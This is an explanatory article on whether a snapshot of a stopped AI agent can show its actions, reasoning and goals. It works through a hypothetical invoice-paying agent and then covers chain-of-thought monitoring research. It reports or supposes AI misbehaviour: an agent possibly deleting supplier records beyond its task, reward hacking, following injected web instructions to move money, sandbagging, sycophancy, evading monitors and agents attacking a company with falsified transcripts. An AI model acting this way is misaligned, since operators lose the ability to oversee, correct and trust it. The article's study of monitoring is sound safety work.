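# What a snapshot of a running AI agent can show: its reasoning, its goals and the actions it has begun

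## What is running when an AI agent runs, and what a snapshot would have to show

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can act through tools and use the results. Someone gives it a task in ordinary words, such as fixing a program or paying a bill, and it may take hundreds of steps before it reports back. Its operator is whoever runs it and can stop it, either the company that developed the model or a customer who uses the model over the internet.

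Operators sometimes stop an agent mid-task because the task has changed or something looks wrong. At that point, some of its actions are finished, some are under way and some are only intended. A snapshot records the state of the agent, and of the systems it acts on, at one moment. People who build and study agents disagree about whether a snapshot can show every action, and whether it can also show the reasoning and goals behind them.

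### How the model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software represents each token as a whole number, its place in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes which tokens are likely to come next. The software picks one of them, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model can process its starting text in a single run, but it writes only one token per run, so a page of output takes hundreds of runs.

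Each pass goes through a stack of layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of what happens inside models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes the layout. At each token position, the model maintains a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Later layers add the information needed to predict the next token, and by the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the prediction. The numbers that a model computes inside itself for each token, including the residual stream, are called activations. If the model has worked out that an invoice looks odd but has not written so, that conclusion would have to show in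 the activations.

Tokens affect one another through a mechanism that engineers call attention. From the vector at each position, a layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains them by their jobs. The query represents the information that would be useful at this position, the key represents what a position has to offer, and the value is the content it contributes. The layer compares the newest query with all the keys, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

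$$\mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{o}_t$ is the result at position $t$, $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the value at position $j$, and $\alpha_{tj}$ is the weight that position $j$ gets. This sum uses only the newest query, but it uses the keys and values of every token so far (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026). The server has already computed the earlier keys and values, so it keeps them in the key-value cache, which grows with every token the model reads or writes. The cache is there for speed, and in principle the server could recompute it from the same tokens and the same model.

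Many agents run on reasoning models, Raschka's term in *Components of A Coding Agent* for models optimised to write out intermediate steps. The text such a model writes for itself before it answers or acts is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace consists of ordinary tokens that the model can use in every later pass, so its contents can change what the model does next.

### How text becomes action

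A model by itself only returns text. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, the only difference between a chatbot and an agent is that an agent gets its own output back as new input, repeatedly, until some condition ends the run. The software that does this is the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, some facts about the computer it is working on, and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a written request to do something, such as running a command with certain arguments. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.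 The transcript is the stored record of the whole run, with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

An agent's list of tools limits what it can do. An agent with no payment tool can write about making a payment but can't make one. The harness also determines which tool calls run immediately, which wait for a person's approval and which it refuses.

Little has to persist between two requests to the model. Bolin explains that in Codex the harness resends the entire conversation each time, so the server doesn't have to store earlier requests. When the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did, the server can reuse its earlier computation, but this is only an optimization. The parts of a running agent, and where they are located, therefore change as it runs. While the model is writing, there are activations and a cache on the developer's servers. While the harness waits for a tool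 to finish, the model may be computing nothing, and the agent then consists of a text file and whatever the tool is doing.

What a snapshot can show also depends on who holds it, and the model's developer is much better placed than a customer. A customer's copy of Codex receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can open. Because a model can take in only so many tokens at once (its context window), Codex also shortens long conversations by replacing old messages with a smaller set that includes another encrypted item. A customer who stops the agent therefore has a transcript with parts they can't read, and has no activations, because the connection to the model carries text.

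An agent can also delegate work. OpenAI's Codex glossary defines a subagent as a child agent that takes on part of a task, and an automation as a task that runs on a schedule. Either may be running while the first agent is idle. The systems the agent acts on, such as file stores, mail servers and banks, also have their own states and keep running when the model pauses.

### Five invoices

Suppose a firm tells an agent to pay five supplier invoices and close the accounts. Banks can be slow, so the agent's harness sends each payment in the background while the model carries on. The operator presses stop partway through.

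At that moment the bank has confirmed payment 1. The agent has sent payment 2 but has not received an answer. The bank is holding an order to make payment 3 at midnight. The agent has planned payments 4 and 5 but not started them. A second agent, which the first one started, is writing to the suppliers. The latest part of the first agent's reasoning trace is a list of reasons for and against deleting the supplier records. The firm used "close the accounts" to mean finishing the month's books, but the words could also mean shutting the suppliers' accounts with the firm.

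| At the moment of the stop | Kind of action | Where the missing fact lies |
|---|---|---|
| Payment 1: the bank has confirmed it | Completed | Nowhere, if the confirmation is right |
| Payment 2: sent, no answer yet | In flight | At the bank |
| Payment 3: due at midnight | Delegated | In the bank's schedule |
| Letters to suppliers: a second agent is writing them | Delegated | With the second agent and the mail server |
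| Payments 4 and 5: not sent | Intended | In the model and its plan |
| Deleting the supplier records: under discussion in the trace | Intended, if the model is disposed to do it | In the model |

An action is in flight when it has been sent but the agent does not yet know its outcome. The bank may have made payment 2, refused it or never received it, and the operator cannot find out which by pressing stop. A draft of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has rules for such cases. The harness can send a message to cancel a request, but the message may arrive after the work is done, and the receiving server may ignore it if the work is complete or cannot be cancelled. The harness should then disregard any late answer. Under these rules, if an operator cancels payment 2, the supplier could still be paid while the transcript contains no answer from the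 bank. The same can happen without an operator's involvement if the harness reaches its time limit and stops waiting. These are general rules for tool requests, and a bank may well add safeguards, such as a reference number for looking up the payment, but the operator still has to ask the bank what happened.

Delegated actions are those the agent has handed to something that runs without it, and stopping the agent often does not stop them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Escape key stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far, but stopping background agents takes a separate key combination, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* similarly lists one command for interrupting the agent's turn and another for stopping the terminals it has left running. A session that a user dispatches from Claude Code's overview screen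 keeps working after the user closes the screen, as Anthropic explains in its guide to that feature. So the operator in the example could stop the first agent and leave the second one writing letters. The second agent has its own completed, in-flight and intended actions: letters the mail server has delivered, one on its way and one half drafted. No command in any harness directly stops payment 3, because the order is in the bank's computer and someone has to cancel it there before midnight.

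Intended actions are the ones the model is disposed to take next but has not sent. Some harnesses keep a list of planned steps, which may show only some of these actions. Codex, for example, can display the agent's plan with each step marked as pending, in progress or completed. Payments 4 and 5 would presumably be marked as pending. Payment 3 might well be marked as completed, because the agent has done its part, although no money has moved. The deletion would probably not be on the list, because it has come up only in the trace, where the model has so far given reasons for and against it. The model may already be disposed to delete the records as it writes those reasons, or it may not yet be disposed either way, in which case there is no intended action to find.

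### Three things "a complete map" can mean

An operator who asks for a complete map of this agent could mean a complete record, a complete reading or a complete account of its effects.

A complete record stores all the state: the transcript, the cache and activations, the harness's own variables, the second agent's conversation, and the state of any outside system that the operator can copy. What a product calls a "snapshot" can contain much less. *Snapshots*, a manual page for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, lists the fields that the toolkit's snapshot function can save: the conversation, the agent's stored variables, the state of the component that manages the conversation, any interruption that is waiting for a person, the standing instructions, and some data from the model's provider, such as the identifiers of earlier responses. The list does not include activations or the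 state of outside systems. Loading an old snapshot therefore restores the earlier conversation but does not reverse payment 1.

Someone who has read the state completely understands what it means. In the example, that would include knowing which sense of "close the accounts" the model is using, whether it is going to delete the records, and what it is trying to achieve by writing to the suppliers.

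A complete account of an agent's effects includes everything it has set in motion in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, makes the relevant distinction between a transcript and an outcome. An agent that books flights may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

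Each of the three can exist without the other two. Suppose the operator is the model's developer and saves every number on its own machines at the instant of the stop. The record of the agent is then complete, but it does not contain the bank's answer on payment 2, and nobody may be able to tell from it whether the model was about to delete anything. Suppose instead that a perfect tool had read the model's activations live and saved nothing. The operator would know exactly what the model was about to do and why, but would have no record to go back to. The operator would still not know whether payment 2 went through, because the model has no information about that either and may be proceeding as if the payment succeeded when the bank has turned it down. Finally, suppose the operator has lost the transcript and spends the afternoon phoning the bank, the mail provider and all five suppliers.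 By evening the operator could have a full account of what the agent did and set in motion, but no way to tell whether the same agent, restarted with the same instructions, would delete the records.

Which of these an operator needs depends on the purpose. The operator needs only an account of effects to get payment 3 cancelled before midnight, but deciding whether to let the agent continue requires at least some insight into the model.

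### Four views, and where they part

There are four views on how an operator should go about this:

- An agent is a digital system, so an operator with access to the machines can copy it whole.
- The best map of an agent is the reasoning it writes down, together with the log of its actions.
- What an agent intends is in its activations, and the operator should read it from there.
- The operator should stop the agent straight away, without waiting for a map, and rely on having made its actions reversible.

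Part of the disagreement is over whether the model contains a settled decision or goal to read when the agent is stopped. The rest is over whether an operator can capture the agent's state together with its effects outside the model, at the bank, in the mail and in other agents.

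## The case that everything can be recorded: copying and replaying a digital system

People who think an operator can copy an agent whole argue that a language model is a program, and that everything it works with is numbers in a computer's memory. A computer can read out its memory exactly and write the same numbers to a disk or another machine. A neuroscientist can record from some of a person's neurons for a while, but can't record the state of all of them at one instant, or restart the person from that instant a hundred times to see what they do. With an agent, both are in principle ordinary engineering. On this view, if an operator can't reconstruct what a stopped agent was doing, it is because someone didn't save all the necessary data.

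### The items to copy

For an agent like the one paying invoices, a full copy would contain:

- **The weights**, which are the fixed numbers that training gave the model. They do not change during a run, so one copy serves every snapshot.
- **The tokens so far**, meaning everything the model has read or written, including its reasoning trace.
- **The key-value cache and the other activations** for those tokens.
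- **The random-number state.** The software usually picks each token at random, favouring those with high scores. Its random numbers come from a formula, and anyone who saves the formula's current state can produce the same draws again.
- **The harness's variables**, such as time limits, requests waiting for approval and the list of background tasks.
- **The sandbox**, which is the closed-off computer where the agent's commands run, with its files and any programs still running.

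The weights, the tokens and the random-number state are the irreducible part on the model's side. The cache and activations follow from the weights and the tokens, because each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream by fixed steps. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write these steps out. For the token at position $p$, in slightly simplified notation:

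$$\mathbf{k}_p = \mathbf{R}_p\,\mathbf{W}_k\,\bar{\mathbf{h}}_p, \qquad \mathbf{v}_p = \mathbf{W}_v\,\bar{\mathbf{h}}_p$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_p$ is the residual stream vector, rescaled to a standard size. $\mathbf{W}_k$ and $\mathbf{W}_v$ are part of the weights, and $\mathbf{R}_p$ is a rotation that depends only on the position. Nothing in these formulas is random. The vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token, so the tokens determine the first layer's keys and values. These determine the vectors that enter the second layer, and so on through the last layer.

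Qasim and colleagues tested this on six small open models, with 135 million to 4 billion weights. In every layer with ordinary attention, the recomputed keys and values exactly matched the cached ones. Each model also wrote the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it, though processing the whole text again for each new token took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. A shortcut for rebuilding the cache failed on layers that attend only to a recent stretch of text. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 29 such layers out of 34, and with the shortcut its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance. The fault seems to be in the shortcut rather than the principle, since Gemma reproduced its 30 tokens when given the whole text again.

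A rebuilt cache can still differ from the original by rounding errors, and researchers report very different sizes for the effect. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three open models with and without the cache, using 16-bit numbers, and found that the texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. That figure would not be a safe basis for planning. The models solved only 1% to 7% of the school mathematics problems, partly because the test cut answers off at 128 tokens, and the two sets of predictions differed much more than rounding alone would suggest.

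A smaller comparison in the same paper, with 600 problems per model, is more believable. In that comparison, the chosen token changed about 1% of the time with 16-bit numbers and never with 32-bit numbers.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran a stricter test on model-serving software. They compared the scores a model computed while writing a text with the scores it computed when a separate copy read the same text back. With the open model Llama 3.1 8B on the widely used program vLLM, the scores matched to the last bit in only 53 of 384 cases. All 384 matched in a vLLM mode that fixes the order of the arithmetic, but with Gemma 3 4B, no mode of vLLM or the competing program SGLang produced more than 192 matches. Scores that differ in their last bits usually still rank the same token highest, so this is compatible with the identical texts that Qasim and colleagues saw. A developer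 can therefore rebuild a close copy of the activations from the text, but has to save the activations when stopping the agent to have the exact numbers it was using.

### How large the record is

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, gives an idea of the sizes. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 80 layers, each with 8 "key-value heads", which are separate sets of keys and values. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the length of each key or value as 128 numbers. At two bytes a number, and counting both keys and values, the cache for one token takes

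$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 328 kB. An agent that has read and written 100,000 tokens has a cache of about 33 GB. Saving the residual stream as well, at 8,192 numbers per layer, would add about 131 GB. The weights take about 140 GB, but the developer already has them.

Each token needs only about four bytes, so the whole text takes up 400 kB. This makes the copying view more practical, because a developer could keep the text and random-number state of every run and rebuild the activations only for the few runs that someone wants to investigate. Keeping the caches of a thousand agents of this size instead would take 33 terabytes for a single moment.

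### Saving the harness and the sandbox

Engineers can also copy a sandbox. If it is a virtual machine (a computer simulated by software), the software can pause it and write its memory and disk to a file, including any half-finished commands. Agent products often save much less. Claude Code keeps checkpoints so that users can undo its work, but Anthropic warns that these cover only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools. They leave out files that shell commands change, most edits by subagents, and normally anything changed outside the session. If the invoice agent deleted the supplier records with a shell command, rewinding to a checkpoint would not bring them back.

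It also matters when a snapshot is saved. The toolkit Strands Agents can save snapshots automatically, at moments listed in *strands.session.snapshot_session_manager*, its reference page for programmers. By default, it saves after the agent finishes responding to a request. If the firm asked for all five payments in one request and the harness crashed halfway, the latest automatic snapshot would date from before payment 1. Programmers can choose to save after every message instead, or save by hand at any point.

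A log can fill some of these gaps. Stately's *Persistence*, a guide to another agent framework, treats the log as the real record and the snapshot as a way to save time. The log lists, in order, every input the harness has accepted, including the results of finished calls. To restore the agent, the framework reruns the harness's program on the log, using the recorded results instead of repeating the calls. The guide recommends taking snapshots only when no requests are pending, because a snapshot cannot hold the state of an unfinished request.

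Payment 2 is such a request. The log would show that the agent sent it but contain no result, and on restarting, the framework would send it again. Stately therefore advises programmers to attach a key to each call so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. Without the key, restoring the agent could pay the supplier twice. Saving the bank's records at the same moment as the agent's is a separate problem.

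### Replaying the agent

Once an operator has a copy, they can restart the agent from it as often as they like and count what it does next. Suppose the operator restores the invoice agent 100 times, with fresh random numbers each time, and it deletes the supplier records in 83 of the replays. The best estimate of the probability of deletion is then 83%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{100}} \approx 0.038.$$

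The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 76% to 90%. A thousand replays would narrow it to about two percentage points either way. Detecting rare actions takes many replays. An agent that deletes the records 3% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of deleting nothing in 100 replays, so a set of replays with no deletions does not show that the agent is safe to continue.

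The replays give the operator a probability of deletion, which doesn't show whether the model already had a plan to delete when it was stopped. In some replays the model presumably goes on listing reasons and decides to delete, and in others it decides against. The count would be the same if the model was already disposed to delete at the stop and 17 replays turned out differently, or if it was undecided and the later tokens determined the outcome.

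The operator could also restore the random-number state instead of drawing fresh numbers. If the computation then repeats exactly, every replay does what the agent would have done had nobody stopped it, at least until it needs a new answer from outside. This method is better for finding out whether this particular run was about to delete the records. But the result depends partly on random draws that had not yet happened at the stop, so the replays can show a deletion even if the model had only a small chance of choosing it. To measure that chance, the operator has to vary the draws.

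### Why replays differ with sampling switched off

Models on shared servers give varying answers even when the software always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, traces the variation to rounding and to other users' requests on the server.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. Another customer's request can therefore change the last digits of the invoice agent's scores. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can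 change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab attributes the differences to routines that add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab points out that a graphics processor (GPU) gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times. After the lab replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller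 model, the replacements raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

The effect is probably larger for agents that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change a model's responses significantly. This is especially true of reasoning models, where small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought. Such a split seems likely to happen in a trace that weighs reasons for and against deleting records.

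Later work has tried to make exact repetition faster and more reliable. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed exact repetition forced the whole batch onto slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why companies use exact-repetition modes mostly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) controls batch sizes instead of replacing all the routines, and reports output 15% to 324% higher than with the replacement routines.

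Qin and colleagues propose a definition of exact repetition. If two requests have the same text and starting random-number state, and run on the same model and set-up, the shorter output must match the beginning of the longer one in its tokens and in every bit of the scores, whatever else the server is doing. They built a serving program, Vosti, to meet this definition and proved much of it correct by machine. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models, but it runs more slowly than the usual serving programs in their default modes.

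Slow replays matter little to an investigator. The harder problem is that the original run must also have used the exact mode. If the agent ran in the ordinary way on a busy server, replays in the exact mode will match one another but may not match what the agent would have done.

### Why replays need simulated tools

A replay also repeats the agent's actions. LangChain's *Use time travel*, a guide to restarting agents from checkpoints, warns that every step after the checkpoint runs again, including calls to the model and outside services, and that the results may differ. If the operator replayed the invoice agent 100 times with its real tools, the agent could send payments 4 and 5 up to 100 times each. The first replay to delete the supplier records would also change the conditions for the others.

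The operator therefore has to replace the real tools with substitutes. This is fairly easy for a database. Neon, a database company, describes saving an agent's state together with a snapshot of its database, and later running the agent against a separate copy so that the live data stays untouched. The operator could give each replay a fresh copy of the supplier records in the same way. The operator can't get a copy of the bank's system, however, and has to write a program that imitates it. That program has to return some answer about payment 2, and the answer may change what the agent does next. An agent that receives "paid" may carry on, while one that receives "refused" may start checking the supplier's details. The count of 83 deletions would then depend on the imitation as well as the agent, so a careful operator would repeat the count with each plausible answer.

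### Who can capture what

The copying view assumes an operator with access to the machines. In practice, access depends on who the operator is:

| Part of the state | The model's developer | A customer using the model over the internet | An outside party, such as the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No |
| Messages, tool calls and results | Yes, as far as the harness sends them to the model | Yes | Only the requests that reach it |
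| Full reasoning trace | Yes | Often only a summary | No |
| Cache and activations | Yes, by saving or recomputing them | No | No |
| Random-number state | Yes, if its servers keep it | No | No |
| Harness variables and sandbox | Only if it runs them | Yes, if it runs them | No |
| Replay | Yes, with simulated tools | Roughly, by sending the conversation again | No |

Even the parts a customer can access may be incomplete. If the model's provider stores the conversation, a Strands Agents snapshot may hold only the identifiers of earlier responses, which are useless once the provider deletes those responses. In the Python version, the standard selection of fields also omits the agent's standing instructions, and any field missing from a snapshot keeps its current value when the snapshot is loaded. So if someone at the firm had added "never delete records" to the instructions after the stop,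 the restored agent would combine the old conversation with the new instruction, and the replays would probably make the original agent seem less likely to delete records than it was.

When an agent such as Codex works on a firm's own computer, no single party can copy everything. OpenAI has the activations, and the firm has the files and the background programs. They would have to cooperate to save both parts as they were at the same moment. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can copy both parts itself, as can a developer running its own agent on its own servers.

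### From a record to a reading

Even if one party holds the complete record, the 33 GB of cached numbers for a model like Llama 3.1 70B have no labels marking any of them as an intention to delete records. That party would still have to interpret the numbers to find out whether the agent had such an intention.

Replays can help an operator interpret the saved state. The tools that restart an agent from a checkpoint generally let the operator edit that state first, which LangChain calls a fork. The operator could change "close the accounts" to "finish the month's books" in the firm's instructions and run another 100 replays. If deletions fell from 83 to 2, the operator would have good evidence that the ambiguous phrase caused most of them, without examining any activations. To be thorough, they would also have to edit the places in the trace where the model had repeated the phrase or drawn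 conclusions from it.

This works only for questions that someone thinks to ask. If the agent had an unexpected reason for having letters sent to the suppliers, the operator could run thousands of replays about the deletion and never discover it. Finding it requires reading the record, and the part a person can read without special tools is the text the model wrote for itself.

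## The case for reading the model's written reasoning and its action log

Supporters of this approach think an agent's written reasoning and action log together give the best picture of the agent that an operator is likely to get. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

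The argument starts from how the model is built. During one pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. A late layer's results can reach an early layer only if the model writes them down as a token and reads it in the next pass. If a task needs more sequential steps than the layers can carry out in one pass, some of the intermediate results have to go through the text. The trace then serves as the model's working memory.

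People might still not understand that text, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn to write from human text and tend to keep using words as people do. They also expect many of the most severe harms, such as sabotaging research undetected, to require long planning. A model planning such harm would have to write at least part of the plan in words people could read.

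Developers train reasoning models mostly by rewarding the final result, which puts less pressure on the trace to look good than on the answer. Korbak and colleagues report traces that contain "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An operator who found the second of these in a payment agent's trace would know what the agent was doing and why.

### Reasoning the task needs and reasoning that accompanies it

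Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that needs to think out loud to complete a task and one that merely tends to. The invoice agent probably needs to write things down to match five invoices against the firm's books, but it can delete the supplier records with one short command, without reasoning in writing first. If it does list reasons before deleting them, that may be only a habit.

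A model's habit of writing down its reasons is still useful to an operator, because it will often reveal a bad one. But when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that the agent is safe, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. This seriously limits what an operator can learn from a stopped agent's trace, since many of the actions they would most like to prevent are as short as that command.

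### What a monitor reads and how researchers score it

Long runs produce too much text for people to read, so developers use monitors. A monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the record of a run and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's newest flagship model, compares three kinds:

- **A reasoning-only monitor** sees the agent's inputs and its trace.
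- **An action-only monitor** sees the inputs, tool calls, tool results and final output, but not the trace.
- **A full-context monitor** sees the trace as well as the tool calls and results. OpenAI uses this kind on Astra's live traffic.

Suppose a monitor reads 200 runs of the invoice agent, and the agent deletes records without permission in 100 of them. The monitor flags 80 of those 100 runs and 10 of the others. Its recall, or sensitivity, is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 10%, and its specificity (the share of harmless runs it leaves alone) is 90%. Researchers often combine sensitivity and specificity into their geometric mean, the g-mean, as in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026):

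$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{0.80 \times 0.90} \approx 0.85$$

OpenAI often reports the square of this number, here 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run would have perfect recall but a specificity of zero, so it would score zero.

A monitor with a good score can still create a lot of wasted work. If one run in 1,000 involves an unauthorised deletion, then in 100,000 runs the same monitor would catch 80 of the 100 bad runs and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if responding takes little effort, such as having the model choose its action again. It would be much less useful if someone had to phone the bank after every alarm.

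### Monitorability and faithfulness

A monitor can fail because the trace leaves out the relevant information or because the monitor can't interpret it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is cheating.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* why a trace can be monitorable without being completely faithful. A model doing long multiplication may skip the step "2 × 2 = 4". The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can multiply single digits can still follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that needs fewer resources, in which a language model scores a trace for legibility and coverage, which are roughly how readable it is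 and how much of the reasoning it contains.

Testing whether a monitor can tell why an agent did something is harder than testing whether it can spot a deletion, because nobody has a list of the true reasons to compare with the monitor's verdicts. Researchers get around this by changing one thing in the agent's input and observing how its behaviour changes. If $p_1$ is the share of runs that show the behaviour with the change and $p_0$ the share without it, then

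$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

is the smallest share of cases for which the change must be responsible, on the assumption that it doesn't stop the behaviour from arising in other ways.

The invoice agent deleted the records in 83 of 100 replays when the instruction contained the phrase "close the accounts", but in only 2 with the clearer instruction, so $R$ is (83 − 2)/83, or about 98%. If a monitor read the 83 traces and identified the phrase as the cause in only 40 of them (48%), its recall would be about 0.48/0.98, or 0.49.

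Small samples can distort these scores. Guan and colleagues ran each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without. Even if a change has no effect, about half of such comparisons will seem to show a positive effect. In an earlier test of whether monitors could spot a model underperforming on purpose, monitorability had seemed to fall as training went on. Guan and colleagues found that the fall was mostly noise, because by then the model was rarely underperforming. They now use 60% of the runs to decide which questions show a real effect, and compute the score from the remaining runs.

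### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the input, as in the example above. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. A third group has outcomes that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

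In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than those given only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also measured monitorability during two large training runs and saw no meaningful decline, though two runs is a small sample. Most of the leading reasoning models it tested were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". However, monitorability was very low in a test of whether traces reveal that a model is telling users what they want to hear.

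Model size also affected how easy a model was to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training differed by a factor of 100 in computing power. It found that a smaller model reasoning at length could roughly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes extra computing and sometimes slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

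In a preliminary study, OpenAI researchers asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint, and left its earlier reasoning in place. Monitors did better when they could read the new reasoning the model wrote in response, and gained less from its answers alone. An operator could likewise ask a restored copy of the invoice agent whether it was going to delete the records. However, the reply would be new text, and the question itself might change what the model was going to do. A customer who receives only a summary of the reasoning would also miss much of the benefit.

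### Monitoring sequences of actions

A person can often tell from a single call in the action log that something is wrong. OpenAI's system card for Astra suggests that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for an action-only monitor to flag. It is harder to tell from the log whether a failure was deliberate or an honest mistake. If the invoice agent paid a supplier the wrong amount, the log would show the amount but might not show whether the agent had misread the invoice.

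OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a further difficulty with long runs. During limited internal use, a model built to work on its own for long periods did things that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught, and the company suspended access. Most safety controls had judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that led to something the user would have refused. If the invoice agent exports the supplier list, changes a folder's permissions and empties an archive, each action might be routine, but together they could be preparations for deleting the records.

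OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. It looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and can pause the session and ask the user to decide. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The post doesn't give a catch rate. The model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replays, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments exactly.

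One action that the new monitor missed shows why an operator has to read the results in a log as well as the calls. The model sent a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out and never executed. Someone who stopped the agent before the timeout would have found the command still pending.

Developers also have to make sure monitoring covers every run. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads their messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and that less than 0.1% of traffic is unmonitored. Even a small gap can matter. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the problems included missing monitoring and falsified transcripts.

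### Whether traces mention what drove the answer

Researchers had doubts about traces well before these measurements. In experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, models often changed their answers because of a hint or a bias in the prompt but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning. The models could answer most of these questions without a trace. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that in such cases the model could be writing the trace to justify an answer it had already reached. When they tested tasks that did require written reasoning, monitoring worked almost perfectly.

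Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using four open models of up to 31 billion weights. The models had to diagnose thyroid conditions, diagnose other illnesses from patient interviews, or guess an athlete's sport from facts such as height and age. The researchers removed one fact at a time and compared the answers, using up to 2,000 traces for each version of a case. They counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. Another language model then judged whether each trace used the fact, only repeated it or left it out.

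The main results are for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. In the thyroid test, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field in the medical record called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never included either fact as a reason. The model could not have reached these answers without its trace, so the trace was not just a justification written afterwards.

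Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the facts affected the answer only at the end, after the reasoning. They took traces written without one of the facts and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred diagnosis no longer changed. They inserted the missing fact at that point, kept the earlier reasoning fixed and measured how much the answer changed. The effect was only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the reasoning, even though the model did not write that these facts were affecting it.

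Bürger and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with the near-perfect results of Emmons and colleagues. A model will probably write about something it has to work on for many consecutive steps, but a fact that slightly biases its reasoning about something else may leave no visible sign. If they are right, an operator could expect the invoice agent's trace to reveal an elaborate scheme to hide deletions from the firm's auditors, but might find no sign there that an ambiguous phrase had been biasing the agent towards deletion.

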